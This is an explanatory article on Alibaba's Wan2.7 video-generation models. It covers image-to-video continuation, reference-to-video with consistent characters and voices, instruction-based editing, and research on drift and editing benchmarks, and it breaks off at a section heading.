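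The other limit is length. Five shots in 15 seconds is enough for an advertisement or the opening of a scene. A 90-second scene would take at least six jobs, and the text-to-video model cannot connect them. Alibaba Cloud's page for the model lists reference material, first and last frames, and video extension as unsupported. Qianwen's promise that the main subject stays consistent between shots therefore applies only within a single clip.

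If the user continues the story in a second job, the detective will probably look like a different man, even if the prompt describes him in more detail. For a character who must appear in several scenes, Alibaba Cloud recommends the reference-to-video model.

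## Image-to-video: fixed first and last frames and continued clips

The image-to-video model can animate a still image, generate the video between a first and a last frame, or continue an existing clip. The text-to-video model cannot continue clips. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Image-to-video 2.7*, Wan2.6's image-to-video model could only animate still images. To generate video between two frames, users had a separate Wan2.2 model whose clips were always five seconds long. Qianwen now directs both tasks to wan2.7-i2v.

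### Three jobs and their inputs

In Alibaba's example of the first job, the user provides a picture of a boy spray-painted on a concrete wall under a railway bridge, along with a recording of a rap. The model makes a ten-second clip in which the boy comes to life and performs the rap, with his lips and movements following the sound.

In the second job, a dew-covered pumpkin cracks open, golden light and white mist come out, and a small rabbit appears inside. The user supplies the first and last pictures, and the prompt describes what happens between them. The prompt matters a lot here because the two pictures alone would fit many other clips, such as one in which the rabbit climbs in from outside.

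The third job starts from a clip of a baker. In the continuation, he carries his glazed bread to the oven, closes the door, smells the bread and says "so good".

| Job | The user must supply | The user may add |
|---|---|---|
| Animate a first frame | a first picture | a recording |
| Fill the gap between two frames | a first and a last picture | a recording |
| Continue a clip | a clip of 2 to 10 seconds | a last picture |

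The service accepts only these six combinations, and any other returns an error, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan image-to-video API reference* (2026). A user cannot supply a last picture alone, or a first picture together with an opening clip. A user also cannot supply an audio recording when continuing a clip, so the model has to generate the baker's line from the prompt. Alibaba does not say whether his voice would match the opening clip if he had already spoken in it.

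The prompt is optional, and users can request several shots in it, as with the text-to-video model. The output takes its aspect ratio from the first image or clip, so users cannot set it separately. The match is approximate because height and width must be multiples of 16. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a 750 by 1000 pixel image becomes an 816 by 1104 video. It makes sense to give the last image the same proportions as the first.

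### The man and the wooden box

Alibaba Cloud demonstrates continuation with a two-second clip of a man and a wooden box. In the prompt, he looks down at the box, bends over, carefully opens the lid and stares inside. His lips tremble, his brow furrows and his eyes widen in horror. The user also supplies the last frame, which presumably shows that expression.

The request sets the resolution to 720p and the duration to 12 seconds. The finished video contains the original two seconds and ten new ones, and ends on the supplied picture. The duration setting therefore counts the whole output:

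new material = duration setting − length of the opening clip

The duration setting includes the original clip, so a user who wanted to add ten seconds to a two-second clip and set the duration to ten would get only eight new seconds. In a second example from the API reference, the input clip is three seconds long and the duration is set to 15. The model adds 12 seconds, and the customer pays for all 15.

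The maximum setting is 15 seconds, including the input clip, so a two-second clip can be extended by up to 13 seconds and a ten-second clip, the longest the service accepts, by up to five. The default setting is five seconds, so a user continuing a ten-second clip has to raise it. Alibaba does not explain what happens if the setting is shorter than the clip.

### How a network works toward a last frame

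Alibaba has not described how Wan2.7 uses the last frame, but on 17 April 2025 it published open weights for a Wan2.1 model that also generates video from a first and last frame. This model has 14 billion parameters and works only at 720p. In the example from Wan (2025), the user supplies the first and last frames of a clip in which a small blue bird takes off from the ground and the camera follows it up into the sky.

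The method extends the masks that Wan2.1 uses for a single starting image. In an 81-frame clip, the software puts the starting picture in frame 1 and the ending picture in frame 81, leaves the 79 frames between them blank, and uses the mask to mark frames 1 and 81 as frames to keep. Because the autoencoder groups the frames after the first in fours, the ending picture shares a latent frame with three blank frames. The mask keeps a separate value for each of the four, so the network can distinguish the picture from the blanks.

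The model generates all the frames together, so the bird's position halfway through can depend on both the first and last frames. If a model generated frames strictly in order, without access to the last picture, the bird might end up in the wrong place and have to jump to its final position.

According to *Wan*, the Wan Team fine-tuned the model on different videos for each task. For continuation, it compared the first 1.5 seconds of each training video with the remaining 3.5 and kept videos in which the two parts were similar. For first and last frames, it increased the share of videos that changed a lot from start to finish. If Alibaba trained Wan2.7 in a similar way, a last frame would be most useful when the scene has to change, because continuation alone would tend to produce footage similar to the input clip.

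The team also found that the supplied frames gave the network too little context, especially when there were few, so it added a second network that summarises the starting image and passes the summary to the transformer.

### The "braking" at the end of a clip

A fixed last frame is useful when clips have to fit together. To connect two finished shots, for example, an editor can supply the last two seconds of the first shot as the opening clip and the first frame of the second shot as the last frame. The generated video then continues from the first shot and ends where the second begins.

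Alibaba Cloud goes further in its announcement, claiming that users can specify the last frame of a continuation and that this ensures smooth transitions and eliminates abrupt "braking" effects. It does not define braking. aifun.cc, a directory of AI tools, describes a "brake feeling" as common in older first-and-last-frame methods and presents combining continuation with a fixed last frame as the solution.

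The effect probably occurs because a still picture shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. A picture of a runner in mid-stride could come from a sprint or from slow motion. A model that must end a clip on that exact picture may slow the runner down before the join, and the next clip, if it begins with the same picture, may start him from a standstill. Two seconds of video show his speed and direction, so a continuation can start with him already running.

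Research on older Wan models supports this explanation. In *Goodbye Drift*, Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) generated long videos in separate spans between fixed frames, and the movement changed unnaturally at some of the joins. They recommend fixing short clips instead of single frames when little else guides the motion.

However, Wan2.7 accepts a clip only at the start and a single picture at the end, so the man with the box could slow down as he approaches his final expression. That hardly matters if he is meant to freeze in horror, but it would matter for a runner. In the editor's bridge, the join to the first shot should be smoother than the join to the second. Alibaba has published no measurements of braking, so "eliminating" is best read as an aim.

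### Building a story longer than 15 seconds

A user can chain continuations to make a longer film:

1. Make a 15-second clip.
2. Cut out its last two seconds and submit them as the opening clip of a new job, with a prompt for what happens next and the duration set to 15.
3. Remove the two repeated seconds from the result and add the remaining 13 to the film.
4. Repeat from the second step, using the end of the newest clip.

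The user has to cut the clip because the service only accepts opening clips of up to ten seconds. After n jobs, the film lasts 15 + 13 × (n − 1) seconds, so seven jobs give 93 seconds.

A longer opening clip gives the model more visual information, which might include a face from the front as well as the side. But with ten-second openings, each job adds only five seconds, so a 90-second film takes 16 jobs. Alibaba also charges for the repeated seconds, so the customer would pay for 240 seconds of video, compared with 105 for the seven-job version.

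Starting each clip from only the last frame of the previous one takes fewer jobs, six for about 90 seconds. It also lets the user add a recording to every clip. However, the movement may stop and restart at each join. Fewer joins would help in every case, and 爱范儿's *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026) reported that Wan3.0 can make a 30-second clip in one job and then continue it.

### Why faces, colours and movement drift

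Each new clip in a chain builds on video the model generated, including its mistakes. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) identifies accumulated errors and drifting attributes, such as a person's appearance, as the two most critical problems in long video.

*Stable Video Infinity* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used Wan2.1's open image-to-video model to study the problem. It chained five-second clips into videos of 50 and 250 seconds. In one test all the clips shared the same prompt, and in another each clip had its own, as in a story. Software scored the videos in per cent. The subject consistency score measures how alike the main subject looks across frames, and the imaging quality score falls with faults such as blur and noise.

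| Wan2.1's score | Same prompt, 50 s | Same prompt, 250 s | New prompts, 50 s | New prompts, 250 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 87.0 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 67.9 |
| Background consistency | 92.5 | 87.3 | 89.8 | 83.5 |
| Imaging quality | 65.7 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 43.4 |

In both tests, consistency fell as the videos got longer. Some of the fall in the story test may be harmless because a story is supposed to change, but that does not explain the almost ten-point drop in imaging quality. The 250-second results come from only 14 videos, so the exact numbers are uncertain. A lack of movement also raises the consistency scores, and one still picture repeated for the whole video scored 100%. The researchers therefore also looked at the videos themselves, and found shifting colours and drifting movement in existing methods.

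Li and colleagues trace the drift to a difference between training and use. In training, the network always starts from a clean picture taken from a real video. When it continues a clip, it starts from its own output, which contains small errors that a viewer of a single clip would hardly notice. Because the network wasn't trained on pictures with such errors, it makes larger ones, which carry over into the next starting picture, and so on. If a face comes out slightly too red at the end of one clip, for example, the model can't distinguish the redness from the face's correct color.

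To test this explanation, Li and colleagues retrained the network with its own errors added to the inputs, so it would learn to correct them. In a short version of this training, subject consistency rose from 66.7% to 94.7%. When they left out the errors in the starting picture but kept the others, consistency reached only 73.8%. Leaving out either of the other kinds of error lowered consistency by about one point or less. This is good evidence that flawed starting pictures cause most of the drift, at least in Wan2.1.

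Wan2.7 may drift less because its clips are longer, so a 50-second film needs three joins instead of the nine in the study. Alibaba may also have trained it to cope with its own errors. The company has published no figures on drift, and customers cannot retrain the model because they have no access to its weights.

The type of scene may also matter. *StableWorld* (2026) tested a different video generator and found that severe breakdown was rare when the scene changed often, but clear when the video stayed in one place and small shifts added up. In the story test on Wan2.1, however, the videos with new prompts scored worse. One difference is that every Wan2.1 clip was still generated from the previous one. A Wan2.7 user can avoid this when the video cuts to a new place by starting from a clean image.

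### Choosing the end frames in advance

Users can also limit drift by preparing a film's key images first. The model then generates one clip from the first image to the second, another from the second to the third, and so on. Each clip starts from a clean image, so errors in one clip cannot pass into the next, and users can remake a bad clip without changing the others.

Bendel and colleagues tested a similar approach on Wan2.1 with VACE, Alibaba's earlier editing system. Their software first generated a sparse set of frames across the whole video, then filled the gaps. They compared it with two systems that extend a video from start to finish, using five 30-minute videos. It scored 68.5 for imaging quality against 61.8 for one system, and 69.6 against 63.5 for the other.

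The test was easier than making a new film, because an existing video guided every frame and the camera stood still. The method failed on a one-minute drone flight. It also depends on good key pictures, since a flaw in one damages all the video built on it. With Wan2.7, the user has to make those pictures, and if the man's coat is brown in one and grey in the next, the model has to change the coat's colour between them.

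The wooden-box combination is a compromise in which the opening clip carries over the previous clip's movement, along with any errors, and the last picture pulls the scene back toward a clean image. It does not help keep the appearance of anything consistent if it is missing from both the opening clip and the last picture. In all five test videos, hands or objects that came into view partway through a span could look different from one appearance to the next. The same problem applies to a character who walks in halfway through a clip, and the image-to-video model, unlike the reference-to-video model, has no input for a separate picture of that person.

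## Reference-to-video: the same characters and voices across shots

The reference-to-video model takes a character's appearance from pictures or clips that the user supplies. A user who submits the same photograph of a detective with every job gets the same character, and the prompt only has to describe what he does.

### Naming people and things in a prompt

According to Alibaba Cloud's API reference for this model, *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, a picture can show a person, animal, object or setting. A clip should show a person, animal or object rather than empty scenery. Each file can show at most one character. A picture may contain several views of its subject, such as the front and back of a costume.

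The prompt refers to pictures as "Image 1", "Image 2" and so on, and to clips as "Video 1", "Video 2". Pictures and clips are numbered separately, in the order the user lists them. If the list runs picture, clip, picture, the names are Image 1, Video 1 and Image 2. A user with only one file can write "reference image" or "reference video" instead.

The prompt can use the file's name alone, as in "Image 1 plays in Image 2", or specify what to take from the file, as in "the cat from Image 1 plays in the room from Image 2". The longer form is probably safer when a picture contains several things.

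Separate counts are new in Wan2.7. Wan2.6 numbered all files together as "character1", "character2" and so on. Some of Alibaba's own examples use the wrong numbers. One request in Qianwen AI's *参考视频生成* lists two clips and then a picture of a guitar, which the prompt calls "Image 3" instead of "Image 1". Alibaba doesn't explain what the model does with a number that matches no file. With a single picture it may still pick the right one, but with four it could put the wrong object in someone's hands.

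### The musician and the passer-by

The main example in Alibaba Cloud's user guide, *Reference-to-video*, uses five references. One character plays a country folk song and remarks on the weather. Another walks past, puts something on the table and says "That sounds beautiful. Can you play it again?"

| Name in the prompt | What the file shows | Role in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | a girl | Walks past the musician, puts down Image 2 and speaks |
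| Video 1 | the musician | Plays the song and speaks |
| Image 2 | an object, probably a bouquet of sunflowers | Image 1 carries it and leaves it on the table |
| Image 3 | an instrument, apparently a guitar | Video 1 holds and plays it |
| Image 4 | a setting with a chair | Provides the place and the musician's seat |

The table follows the prompt in the sample code. Alibaba Cloud prints a slightly different prompt above the code, in which the instrument is Image 2, the chair comes from Image 3 and the sunflowers are described only in words. Pasted into the code, that prompt would identify the flowers as the instrument, because the code's Image 2 shows the flowers.

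The files supply the characters' faces, hair and clothes, so the prompt leaves those out and describes what the characters do, what they say and where the flowers end up. The flowers end up on a table that has no file of its own, so either it appears in Image 4 or the model has to generate it without a reference.

The prompt doesn't specify multiple shots either, yet Alibaba Cloud labels the result as multi-shot. Prompt rewriting is switched off in the request, so if the published clip came from this request, the model divided the scene into shots by itself. The detective story couldn't demonstrate this because it came with a detailed shot list.

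The job may take longer than the usual one to five minutes. It took almost 17 minutes in Alibaba Cloud's sample response for this scene, dated 17 April 2026, and a simpler café scene took about seven.

### Giving each character a voice

The user also submits two voice recordings, one for each character, which brings the total to seven files. In the code, each recording is in the same entry as a picture or clip, which ties the voice to that character. When the prompt has Image 1 speak, the line should be in the voice attached to Image 1.

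If a reference clip has sound, the model takes the character's voice from it unless the user adds a separate recording, which replaces the clip's voice. This helps when the clip's soundtrack is noisy or when an actor should speak with someone else's voice. Alibaba doesn't say what happens when the reference is a picture without a recording. The model presumably makes up a voice, which could change from one job to the next.

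The recording lasts 1 to 10 seconds. The model copies only its timbre, the sound quality that makes a voice recognisable, so the words don't matter, although Alibaba Cloud recommends using the same language as the prompt. Because so little speech is enough, a user could easily imitate someone who has not consented.

Unlike the text-to-video model, the reference-to-video model doesn't accept a finished soundtrack, so the user can choose the musician's voice but can't supply the song. A second job with the same files would probably have him play a different tune. The voice recording also doesn't determine how he delivers a line, such as whether he sounds tired or amused.

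The two developer sites differ on where the voice recording goes in a request. Qianwen AI lists it as a setting for the whole request, which would give two speakers the same voice. Alibaba Cloud's code is the better guide because it attaches a recording to each character, which the promised separate voices require.

In a second example, two characters meet beside a rusty wall. The character from Image 2 walks in from the left, and the video cuts to a close-up of him. The character from Image 1, who is leaning against the wall, turns her head and asks why he came. He replies, "Let's talk." Each character comes from a still picture and has a separate voice recording. Only the file names link the lines to the speakers, so a wrong number in the prompt could swap the voices as well as the faces.

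### Five characters or five references?

Alibaba Cloud announced consistency for "up to five distinct characters". The API accepts up to five reference pictures and clips in total, and objects and settings count toward that limit. If each has its own file,

characters + objects + settings ≤ 5

The musician's scene already uses all five references: two characters, two objects and one setting. To add a listener with a fixed face, the user would have to remove the picture of the guitar, the flowers or the room. A scene can have five fixed characters only if everything else comes from the prompt or a first frame. The claim of five characters is therefore correct as an upper limit, but many scenes with specific props and places will have room for only two or three.

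The wording probably goes back to Wan2.6. An older guide with the same title, Alibaba Cloud's *Reference-to-video* of March 2026, also promises "up to five characters", but it calls a guitar "character3" and a background "character4", so a character there is simply a reference. Of Alibaba's pages for Wan2.7, Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-r2v* mentions up to five mixed image and video inputs, while Qianwen AI's guide still promises five characters on screen together. Wan2.6 already accepted five references, but only three could be clips. In Wan2.7 all five can be clips, and the user can now supply a separate voice for each character.

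Users can save reference slots by describing ordinary things in words, such as the sunflowers in the musician's scene, where any bouquet of them would do. A guitar that an advertiser wants to sell needs a reference image, because the model would otherwise generate a different one.

The example scenes in Alibaba Cloud's guide have at most two characters, so they don't show how well the model handles five. *Aura* (2026) explains that with several references, the model has to match each identity to its correct role as well as preserve it. It may give the guitar to the passer-by or put her on the chair. It may also mix features from different people, such as by dressing the passer-by in the musician's jacket, a common failure that *MultiBinder* (2026) calls identity blending. Each additional character makes the job harder, since two characters form one pair that the model could confuse and five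 form ten.

Similar characters are probably harder to keep distinct than a boy and a robot. *MultiBinder* tests this with 100 sets of references whose subjects range from clearly different to very similar.

Alibaba has not disclosed how Wan2.7 connects a name such as "Image 1" to a picture. *Aura* describes one method from another system, BindWeave, which places the reference pictures among the words of the prompt and passes the sequence through a language model that also handles images. The language model can then relate "holds" to one picture and "walks past" to another before the video network runs. This method would suit prompts like Alibaba's, but there is no evidence that Wan2.7 uses it.

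### A storyboard in a single picture

A user can also supply one picture divided into panels, like a comic page. The model recognises the layout and turns the panels into shots. Alibaba Cloud recommends using only one such storyboard per job.

In the guide's example, a cartoon boy and a small flying robot look for treasure in a forest. The storyboard is a grid of nine panels. The prompt starts with "Reference image" and sets the style, then describes the boy's round hat, backpack and short cloak, the robot's round body and blue eyes, and the forest. It also tells the model to keep the characters and forest consistent. Nine numbered shots follow:

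1. Light falls between the tall trees in a wide view.
2. The boy pushes vines aside.
3. The robot flies beside him and scans the way ahead.
4. An old map unfolds in his hands.
5. His face lights up.
6. The two jump over roots and a stream.
7. A mossy chest appears behind the vines.
8. Its edge glows gold.
9. They stand in front of it and look at each other in surprise.

The clip's nine shots share ten seconds, so they average about 1.1 seconds each, or 33 frames at 30 frames per second. The detective's five shots had three seconds each. Viewers can notice a glowing edge in one second, but unfolding a map or jumping across roots and a stream may need longer. If the jump took two seconds, the other eight shots would have one second each.

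The user can slow the story down by making the video longer. The API allows 15 seconds when all the references are pictures, which would give each shot about 1.7 seconds. In Qianwen AI's *Wan 2.7 -- Generate from reference*, users can also give times for the scenes, as in the detective prompt. According to Alibaba Cloud, the prompt doesn't have to describe every panel, because the model fills in the content between the key shots.

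The storyboard uses only one of the five places, although it shows two characters, the forest and the framing of every shot. The user can also correct the plan before paying for the video, for example by fixing a panel where the boy's cloak is missing. Alibaba promotes Wan2.7-Image for making storyboards, among other things.

Each panel has only a ninth of the picture's area, which limits its detail. In a storyboard of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a panel measures 640 by 360, half the width and height of a 720p frame. To show the boy's face at full 720p detail, the user would need a storyboard of at least 3840 by 2160. The API accepts pictures up to 8,000 pixels wide or high, with a maximum file size of 20 megabytes.

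Voices are another weak point. In a second storyboard, a young woman buys a drink in a convenience store and the clerk speaks one line, but the user supplies no voice recording. Adding one might not help, because a recording is attached to a whole image and this one shows two people. Alibaba does not explain which of them would get the voice, and its guide has no example that combines a storyboard with separate pictures of the characters.

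### Starting from a chosen frame

The user can add one first frame to the references. In Alibaba Cloud's example, the first frame shows a blue planet from above. The camera then moves in on the character in Image 1, who is eating the food in Image 2 and asks, "Why is no one coming to play with me?" The prompt doesn't have to mention the first frame, and the video's aspect ratio roughly matches that frame's.

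According to the API reference, if the character is already in the first frame, the references reinforce their appearance or supply a voice. If not, as in the planet example, the references determine how the character looks when they appear.

This gives users another way to continue a story. They can use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next and submit the original character pictures again. The frame carries over the room and everyone's position, while the pictures show each face clearly, which might reduce drift. Alibaba has published no test of this. Motion may still slow down where the clips join, and users can't give this model an image to end the clip on.

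According to Alibaba Cloud, a first frame doesn't count toward the limit of five reference pictures and clips, but according to Qianwen AI it does. If Alibaba Cloud is right, the musician's room could be shown in the first frame instead, leaving a place for a third character.

### Ten seconds or fifteen?

Published limits on clip length differ. Magnific's *Alibaba WAN 2.7 integration* lists 2 to 10 seconds, while WaveSpeedAI, another company that offers the model, lists up to 15. The 10-second limit also appears in Alibaba's documentation from April 2026, including Alibaba Cloud's *参考生视频*, the Chinese version of the guide.

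Alibaba Cloud's API reference and Qianwen AI's newer guide both say that clips can last 2 to 15 seconds if all the references are pictures, and 2 to 10 seconds if at least one is a video. A filmmaker can therefore make a 15-second scene with characters taken from photographs, despite the ten-second limit in the April guide.

The musician's scene can last only ten seconds because the reference for the musician is a video clip. The user could replace the clip with a still picture and keep the voice recording, which would raise the limit to fifteen seconds. But a clip can show a face from several angles, while with a photograph the model may have to generate the profile without a reference.

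Alibaba gives no reason for the shorter limit, but its billing rules may explain it. Each reference clip can last up to 30 seconds, but the service charges for at most five seconds of reference clips in total. If the model also uses at most five seconds, that and ten seconds of new video add up to 15. It would then make sense to show the character clearly at the start of each clip, especially with five clips, since the model would use only one second of each.

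### What references keep the same

A character can stay recognisable while their clothes change by mistake. *MBench* (2026), a test of how well video models preserve what they have already shown, therefore measures identity and appearance separately. It tracks identity with face-recognition software, and appearance with an outline of the whole body that includes clothing, hairstyle and accessories. A head-and-shoulders portrait shows the face but little of the outfit, so for a full-length shot the user needs a reference picture that shows the whole outfit, including the shoes.

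| What should stay the same | What the user can supply | What the prompt still has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Face | a picture or clip | expression, injuries, age |
| Clothing and hair | a picture or clip that shows them | changes of clothes, rain, dirt |
| Voice | a recording or a clip with sound | the words and the way of speaking them |
| Setting | a background picture or storyboard | whatever lies outside the picture |
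| Position | a first frame, for the start only | where everyone goes afterwards |
| Props that change | a picture of one state | every later state |
| Story logic | a storyboard, for the order of shots | causes, and what happened in earlier clips |

Alibaba's claim of "cross-video consistency" depends on the user supplying the same files each time. If the musician plays again in a second clip, the same five references should give him the same face, voice and guitar. But the model has no record that the girl left her flowers on the table, and the reference picture shows only what they look like, so the prompt has to place them there. If the flowers have wilted by the third clip, the reference picture becomes a disadvantage because it shows them fresh.

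The convenience-store prompt handles such details better than the detective prompt. It specifies that the woman's shoulders are damp when she comes in from the rain, and in the final shot she is holding the drink she picked up three shots earlier.

Prompts and references can also conflict. In *Wan2.7-Video实测*, a hands-on test from April 2026, the reseller 302.AI asked the model for an advertisement based on a picture of a handbag, and the bag in the video had a strap that the picture did not show. 302.AI called this a fatal flaw, but its prompt had told the woman in the advertisement to adjust "the strap", which may have caused the error. Alibaba doesn't explain whether the prompt or the picture should take precedence. It is safest to leave out of the prompt any detail that the reference contradicts. If the strap still appears, the user can run the job again or try to remove it with the editing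 model.

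## Video editing by written instruction

Removing a strap from a handbag is a typical job for the editing model. The original clip can come from a camera or another AI model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, divides such editing into three steps: the model identifies what the instruction refers to, changes it, and preserves everything else. A convincing result can still be wrong, for example if the strap disappears but a woman's face also changes.

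### What goes in and what comes back

The user supplies one clip of 2 to 10 seconds, an instruction and, if needed, reference images. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference*, the clip must be an MP4 or MOV file of at most 100 megabytes, and the instruction can have up to 5,000 characters. Reference images show things the clip lacks, such as clothes for a character to wear.

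The service returns one clip at 720p or 1080p, normally as long as the original and with about the same aspect ratio. In the other Wan2.7 models, the duration setting determines the length of the new video, but here it can only shorten the clip. If a user sets it to four seconds for a ten-second clip, the service uses only the first four seconds.

This restricts how users can repair clips from the other models. The 15-second detective story is too long to edit in one job, but the user can cut out the faulty three-second close-up, edit it and put it back. A change to the whole story, such as a new coat, would take two jobs, and the coat could look different in each half unless a reference image shows it.

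Editing usually takes one to five minutes, like the other jobs. But in an Alibaba Cloud sample response dated 10 April 2026, changing the clothes in a five-second clip took about ten and a half minutes.

### From masks to sentences

Alibaba's earlier editing service, built on VACE, left more decisions to the user. In Alibaba Cloud's *General video editing*, the user first chooses one of five functions: combining reference images, repainting a whole clip, editing part of it, extending it in time or widening the frame. To edit part of a clip, the user can mask the area. The user only needs to mask one frame, because the software follows the masked object through the rest of the clip.

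In one example, a lion in a suit sips coffee in a Parisian café. The mask marks the lion's place, and the prompt describes the whole café. A Wan2.7 instruction can be as short as "Change the cat to a dog". Qianwen's *General video editing* covers both models:

| | Earlier service (Wan2.1) | Editing model (Wan2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | one of five functions | the instruction |
| Area to change | a mask or the prompt | the instruction |
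| Longest clip | 5 s | 10 s |
| Resolution | 720p | 720p, 1080p |
| Sound | none | original or new |

Writing a sentence is easier than drawing a mask, but less exact. If three similar cups stand on a table, the user has to describe which one to change instead of marking it. Liang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoT-Edit* that text alone often fails to express exact spatial relationships and leaves the target ambiguous. A mask also marks what the model should leave alone. With Wan2.7, a user who needs a logo to stay intact has to say so in the instruction and check the result.

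The earlier service also has settings that Wan2.7 lacks. When users repaint a clip, they can choose what to preserve, such as body movements with or without facial expressions, and how closely the new clip follows the original.

Alibaba Cloud recommends the newer model but describes masks and frame expansion as strengths of the older one. Wan2.7 can change a clip's aspect ratio, for example from widescreen to vertical, but Alibaba doesn't explain whether the model crops the picture or generates new edges.

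### The documented kinds of edit

Alibaba Cloud's editing guide has 22 example prompts in its catalogue. The table gives one for each main kind of edit.

| Edit | Alibaba's example | What must change | What must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Put a square of black chocolate in a cup | the cup's contents | the cup and its surroundings |
| Remove | Take out a train | the train and the view behind it | the rest of the landscape |
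| Replace | Turn a cat into a dog | body, fur and gait | the animal's place in the scene |
| Season | Make it a snowy winter | trees, ground and light | the river |
| Weather | Turn a cloudy day sunny | sky, brightness and shadows | people and their actions |
| Light | Change white light to warm light | the colour of the whole picture | detail in the skin |
| Background | Move a woman to a gym | everything behind her | her actions |
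| Style | Make a watercolour painting | every surface | layout and movement |
| Action | Have a man drink a spoonful of soup | his arm, mouth and spoon | the man and the room |
| Emotion | Make a girl sad and tearful | her expression | her identity |
| Dialogue | Give two speakers new lines | words and lip movements | voices and tone |
| Camera | Circle a person clockwise | the view in almost every frame | the person and the place |
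| Copying | Reuse a clip's camera movement at an awards ceremony | people and setting | the camera movement |

These edits differ greatly in difficulty. *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editing models on instructions that each combined about three changes. The researchers come from Nanjing University and from Kuaishou, whose Kling video models compete with Wan. They counted a change as successful only if the model made it and the result looked realistic.

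| Kind of change | Best score among eight open models |
|---|---|
| Style | 88% |
| Background | 80% |
| Adding a subject | 61% |
| Removing a subject | 59% |
| Replacing a subject | 52% |
| Motion | 32% |
| Camera | 23% |

The two closed models, including Wan2.7, also did worse on camera, motion and subject changes than on style and background changes. This is probably because a style change can keep the layout and motion of the original clip. A new action or camera path requires frames with a different layout, so the model can reuse less of the original.

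### Objects and their traces

Removing an object from a video can leave its effects behind. A train, for example, casts a shadow, is reflected in windows and blows the grass beside the track, and these effects remain if the model removes only the train. The test set of 150 edits in *Aurora* (2026) therefore records the physical effects of each object to be removed. A model in this test also gets the lowest mark for following the instruction if it fills the gap with a new object, such as a bus in place of the train.

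Replacing an object combines removal and addition. A dog that replaces a cat hides more of the room if it is larger, and reveals floor the cat had covered if it is smaller. It also has to move like a dog while following the cat's route. In another of Alibaba's examples, a cat replaces a singing girl, and its mouth has to match her song.

A reference picture narrows down how the new object looks, but not how it behaves. In an example from Alibaba's guide, a man with a horse's head puts on a striped sweater taken from a reference picture. The model has to wrap the sweater around his body and make its stripes bend and fold as he moves.

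### Weather, background and style

Changing the weather in a video can also require changes to shadows and reflections. People cast only faint shadows on a cloudy day, so when the model adds sunshine, it has to give them shadows that all fall in the right direction and move with them. In the winter example, the prompt asks the model to keep the river the same, although the water may need to reflect snow-covered trees.

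The hard part of putting the woman in the gym is matching her to the new background. Her feet have to touch the gym floor, the light on her face has to suit the room, and no bits of the old background can remain around her hair. If the camera moves, the gym's perspective has to shift at the same rate.

A style change applies to the whole picture, so the model doesn't have to hide a boundary between old and new. Some styles still make consistency difficult. In an 8-bit pixel style, another of Alibaba's examples, a distant face may be only a few blocks wide, too small to show who it is. To turn a cartoon into a live-action film, the model has to invent skin and fabric that the cartoon doesn't show and keep them the same in every frame.

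### Why the prompts say "Keep everything else the same"

Six of the 22 example prompts include an instruction to keep everything else the same. Three more include an instruction to keep something specific: the river, the woman's actions or the speakers' voices. All nine are for changes to objects, surroundings or behaviour. None of the prompts for a new style, a new camera movement or copying includes such an instruction, probably because little of the original picture would stay the same.

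The phrase partly replaces a mask by limiting what the edit may change. "Make the man in the video take a spoonful of soup and drink it" sets no such limit, so a clip in which the man also has a new shirt would still match the instruction. With the phrase added, it would not. The phrase may also limit how far prompt rewriting, which is on in all of the guide's sample requests, alters the instruction.

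Models often have to trade making the requested change against preserving the rest of the video. Wu and colleagues found that Ditto, an open model, made roughly half of the requested changes, about as many as several rivals. But it scored only 58 out of 100 for preservation, compared with 70 to 86 for the other open models. VACE scored 82 but made only 23% of the changes. A preservation score means little by itself, because a model that returned the original clip would get full marks. The test put VACE at a disadvantage because it didn't provide the masks that VACE normally uses for local edits.

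If an instruction says to remove a train and keep everything else unchanged, the model can't follow it literally, because it would then keep the train's shadow. "Everything else" has to mean everything the edit doesn't affect, and the model must infer what that includes. A more specific instruction, such as "Remove the train and its shadow, and keep the people on the platform unchanged", leaves less to infer.

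### New actions and expressions

In the soup example, the man has to fill his spoon, lift it and drink within the original length of the clip, so the new action replaces whatever he was doing. The edit may also break continuity with the next shot. If he originally ended with his hands on the table but now ends with a spoon at his mouth, he will seem to jump at the cut. The editing model doesn't let the user set the last frame, so the user may have to edit the next shot too or cut away to something else.

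Making a face sad changes fewer pixels, but people notice small errors in faces. The girl has to remain the same person while her eyes, brow and mouth change, and a tear has to run down her cheek without jumping from frame to frame. In the English prompt she "starts to cry", which could include sobbing, while in Alibaba Cloud's Chinese version she only sheds tears. A user who wants silent tears can specify them in the prompt.

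### New lines in the same voice

In Alibaba's dialogue example, the prompt is to keep two speakers' voices and tone while the one on the left says "Mom, what color is this?" and the one on the right answers "It's green, baby". The words "left" and "right" match each line to a speaker, whereas the reference-to-video model uses separate voice recordings for this.

Changing the dialogue in a video means changing both sound and picture. The model has to learn each voice from the original soundtrack, where another speaker, music or traffic may cover it, and produce new words in that voice. It also has to change the lips, jaw and cheeks to match. Gestures are a subtler problem because people often nod or raise a hand on the word they stress, and the stressed word in the new sentence may come at a different moment.

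A new line of dialogue has to fit the time available. If a character originally says "Yes" in half a second, a ten-word replacement needs several more seconds. The edit can't extend the clip, so the character may have to speak too fast or start too early. Translations cause the same problem when the new language needs more syllables. A line about as long as the original is safest.

The user also can't supply the new line as a recording, because the editing model doesn't accept audio files. The model in *SkyReels-V4* does accept audio references. To use an actor's recording with Wan2.7, a filmmaker could give the image-to-video model the recording and a still from the scene. The lips would follow the recording, but the model would generate the rest of the movement from scratch.

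### Keeping or regenerating the sound

The API has two audio settings. "origin" keeps the original soundtrack. With "auto", the default, the audio depends on the prompt. If the prompt describes sound, the model may generate new audio. Otherwise, it keeps the original according to the April reference, or may keep it according to the current Chinese reference. "origin" is therefore the safer choice for anyone who needs the original sound.

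The "origin" setting is wrong for new dialogue because the old words would play over the new lip movements. It suits the singing cat better, since the song should stay the same.

The train is harder to deal with because "origin" keeps its noise after the train is gone, and "auto" may do the same since the prompt doesn't mention sound. The user could ask the model to remove the noise, but it might then regenerate the whole soundtrack, including a conversation on the platform. Alibaba documents no way to keep one sound while changing another. If the clip has important dialogue, the user can keep the original soundtrack and reduce the noise in audio software.

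### A camera path that nobody filmed

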